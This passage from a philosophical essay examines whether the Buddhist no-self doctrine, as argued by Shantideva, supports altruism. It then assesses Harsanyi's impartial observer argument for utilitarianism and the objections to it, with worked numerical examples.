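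Shantideva replies that series and collections are not real. In the translation given in the Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.101*, what we call "myself" is like a line of ants or a marching army, which is nothing more than the ants or soldiers in it. He concludes that suffering has no owner and that we should prevent it simply because it is suffering. If someone asks why we should prevent it at all, he answers that everyone agrees we should, so we must either prevent all suffering or not bother even with our own.

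Garfield, Jenkins and Priest (2014) note that an anonymous editor appears to have added the verses about ownerless suffering to the text later. Scholars disagree about what the verses are for. Lele, in *The Metaphysical Basis of Śāntideva's Ethics*, holds that Shantideva uses his claims about reality as premises for conclusions about how to live. Harris once suspected that the verses were a meditation exercise, but now reads them as an argument as well.

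### Caring about nobody

The chief objection is that someone who loses her reason for caring about herself need not gain a reason to care about others, and might stop caring about anybody's future. Harris (2011) poses a dilemma in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?* (*anātman* is the doctrine that there is no self). If the links between today's thoughts and tomorrow's give us a reason to prevent tomorrow's pain, then each of us may give our own future priority, because these links are much stronger within one person's life. If the links don't matter, it is unclear why we should prevent tomorrow's pain at all.

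Shantideva relies on everyone's agreement that suffering should be prevented. Harris points out that nearly everyone also agrees that we may give our own welfare some priority. Both beliefs are common among people who think that they and others are lasting selves. If Shantideva uses the no-self doctrine to reject the belief that we may prioritise our own welfare, he can't assume that the belief that suffering should be prevented is still justified. Harris imagines a world in which suffering occurs only in isolated flashes, unconnected with any other mental events, and he has no clear sense that we would be obliged to prevent it.

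The flashes are so unfamiliar that our reactions to them may not tell us much. A man with his hand on a hot stove is a better example. He doesn't need a theory of the self to see that his pain is bad and that he has a reason to stop it. If the pain is bad because of how it feels, then an equal pain in someone else is bad too. But this doesn't show that the man has as much reason to stop the other person's pain, because a reason to act may depend on his relation to the pain as well as on how bad it is. Shantideva needs the further premise that everyone has a reason to prevent suffering wherever it occurs. With that premise, the no-self doctrine removes the usual excuse for putting oneself first. Someone who rejects the premise can accept the doctrine, and even the extreme claim that she has no reason for special concern about her own future, and still be indifferent to everyone else.

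The philosopher Mark Siderits has tried to strengthen the argument by explaining why we think of ourselves as lasting people at all. On his account, which Harris discusses in both papers, thinking this way is a useful habit. Each of us is usually in the best position to prevent pain in one particular series of experiences, and someone who thinks of that series as "me" will remember to floss. The reason to floss is that toothache is bad, whoever has it. If the habit's only purpose is to reduce pain, we should drop it whenever we could prevent more pain by helping somebody else.

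Harris replies that the habit has other purposes. As Wolf's examples suggest, someone who thinks of her future as her own can also learn an instrument or keep a friend for life. Shantideva answers this earlier in the same chapter, where he imagines looking at rotting corpses in a charnel ground. He says that people who find corpses repellent still enjoy living in a village, which is only a charnel ground full of moving ones. If wealth, love and achievement never bring lasting satisfaction, they are a poor reason for giving one's own life priority. The argument now depends on a bleak view of ordinary life as well as on the no-self doctrine, and one can easily accept the doctrine without that view.

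Dufner makes the more modest claim that weak links over time reduce the conflict between self-interest and morality. In her example, you could plot against your brother to get extra household items when your parents die in a few decades. Suppose the plot would raise your well-being by 10 units and lower his by 18, and you give his good half as much weight as your own. You count his loss as 9, so you will go ahead. If you discount your own distant gain by 20%, it falls to 8 and you will leave him alone. But this works only because you already cared about him. If you gave his good no weight, the plot would still be worth 8 to you.

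*An analysis of decision-making under uncertainty about personal identity* argues that even a completely selfish person should become less egoistic if she is unsure what a self is. This argument faces a similar problem. Doubting that next year's pain will be hers gives her a reason to care less about it, but it gives her a selfish reason to care about a stranger's pain only if she thinks that pain might be hers too.

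### An equal chance of being anyone

Another way to get from self-interest to impartiality is to keep the selfish motive but imagine that the person doesn't know who she is. Harsanyi proposed this in 1953. An impartial observer ranks societies as she would if she had an equal chance of being each person in them, and she follows the rules of expected utility. If there are *n* people, and the life of person *i* in society *x* has a utility of u_i(x), the value of the society is

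$$W(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x)$$

Suppose the director's treatments are for two people, the observer has an equal chance of being either one, and her utilities equal their units of well-being. She values the treatment that gives 16 and 0 at 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 0 = 8, and the one that gives 7 and 7 at 7, so she agrees with the utilitarians. But the utilities in this formula represent which gambles she would accept. If she is cautious and her utility is the square root of well-being, the values are 2 and 2.65, and she chooses 7 and 7. The argument therefore leads to utilitarianism about well-being only if it is right to be neutral about risks to well-being.

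Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, questions the assumption of equal chances. Harsanyi moves from impartiality to ignorance of who one is, and from there to equal probabilities. Mongin finds neither step compelling and the second especially easy to criticise. Rawls thought that someone so ignorant shouldn't use probabilities at all. The exact probabilities matter here, because an observer who gave herself less than a 43.75% chance of being the person who gets 16 units would prefer 7 and 7.

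The observer's ignorance can also be more or less complete. William Vickrey had described a similar choice in 1945, and later compared the chooser to an immigrant who keeps her own tastes but doesn't know what income she will have in each country. Harsanyi's observer must also imagine having the other person's tastes, education and psychological makeup. Mongin considers this a better test of impartiality, because a person who judges everyone's life by her own tastes is still judging from her own point of view. But if the observer takes on everything about another person, it is hard to say in what sense *she* would be the one living that life.

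Whether the observer has any chance of being someone else depends on what a person is. If each of us is a soul with no essential characteristics, the idea of such a chance makes sense. Parfit says that on this view he might have been Kant and Kant might have been him, although nobody would have noticed any difference. But many philosophers think a person could only have grown from the particular pair of cells he or she did grow from. If they are right, the observer's chance of being anyone else is zero.

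Accounts based on psychology don't help the observer either. Adler (2014) objects in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* that other people may have characteristics she couldn't acquire without ceasing to be herself. If a person consists of connected memories, intentions and traits, then someone with all of Kant's is Kant. The observer is like the dying man who was told he would come back as a child with the child's own mind and brain, since her supposed possibilities are all the same one. On the no-survival view, she won't even become her own later self.

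She could instead already be one of the people and have forgotten which one. This ignorance makes sense on every account of identity, as it did for the copies who woke in identical rooms. But we learn from it only what a self-interested person would choose if she forgot who she was. A rich man who remembers that he is rich can ask why he should make the same choice, and we would need to give him a moral reason.

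Even if it makes sense to say that the observer has a chance of being each person, she may not treat this chance like others. *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes "accidents of birth", which determine who the observer is, from "life chances", which determine what happens to the people in the society. Suppose two children need a medicine and there is only one dose. If we give it to the elder child, the observer has a 50% chance of getting it, because she might be that child. If we toss a coin, she also has a 50% chance, whichever child she is. Many people would think the coin fairer. Harsanyi replied that the "great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given each child an equal chance. Grant and colleagues show that his version of utilitarianism follows only if the observer is indifferent between the two kinds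 of lottery. If she isn't, she can give weight to fairness. Anyone who thinks that nobody was waiting to be born as one child or the other has good reason not to be indifferent.

We can also give up the idea that the observer might become anybody. Parfit describes a detached observer, who imagines being none of the people affected. Adler replaces empathy with sympathy, so that the observer cares about each person without imagining herself as that person. The fraction 1/*n* can then measure how much she cares about each person, much as Greaves's caring measure does for branches. This approach doesn't require souls, but we can no longer use the rules for choosing under risk to show that the observer should add up everyone's well-being, because she can care equally about two people and still add the square roots of their well-being instead.

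Harsanyi had another argument for adding people's utilities, which doesn't involve becoming anyone. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains that the argument applies expected utility theory to what is good for each person and to what is morally better. It connects the two with *ex-ante Pareto*, the principle that one prospect is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. It follows that moral value is a weighted sum of people's utilities.

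But we can't apply this principle until we know who "everyone" is. If the director's treatments are for the two halves of one woman's life, and her life as a whole goes better with 16 and 0, then that treatment is better for her and worse for nobody, so the director must choose it. If we count person-stages instead, one stage gains 9 units and the other loses 7, and the principle doesn't determine which treatment the director should choose.
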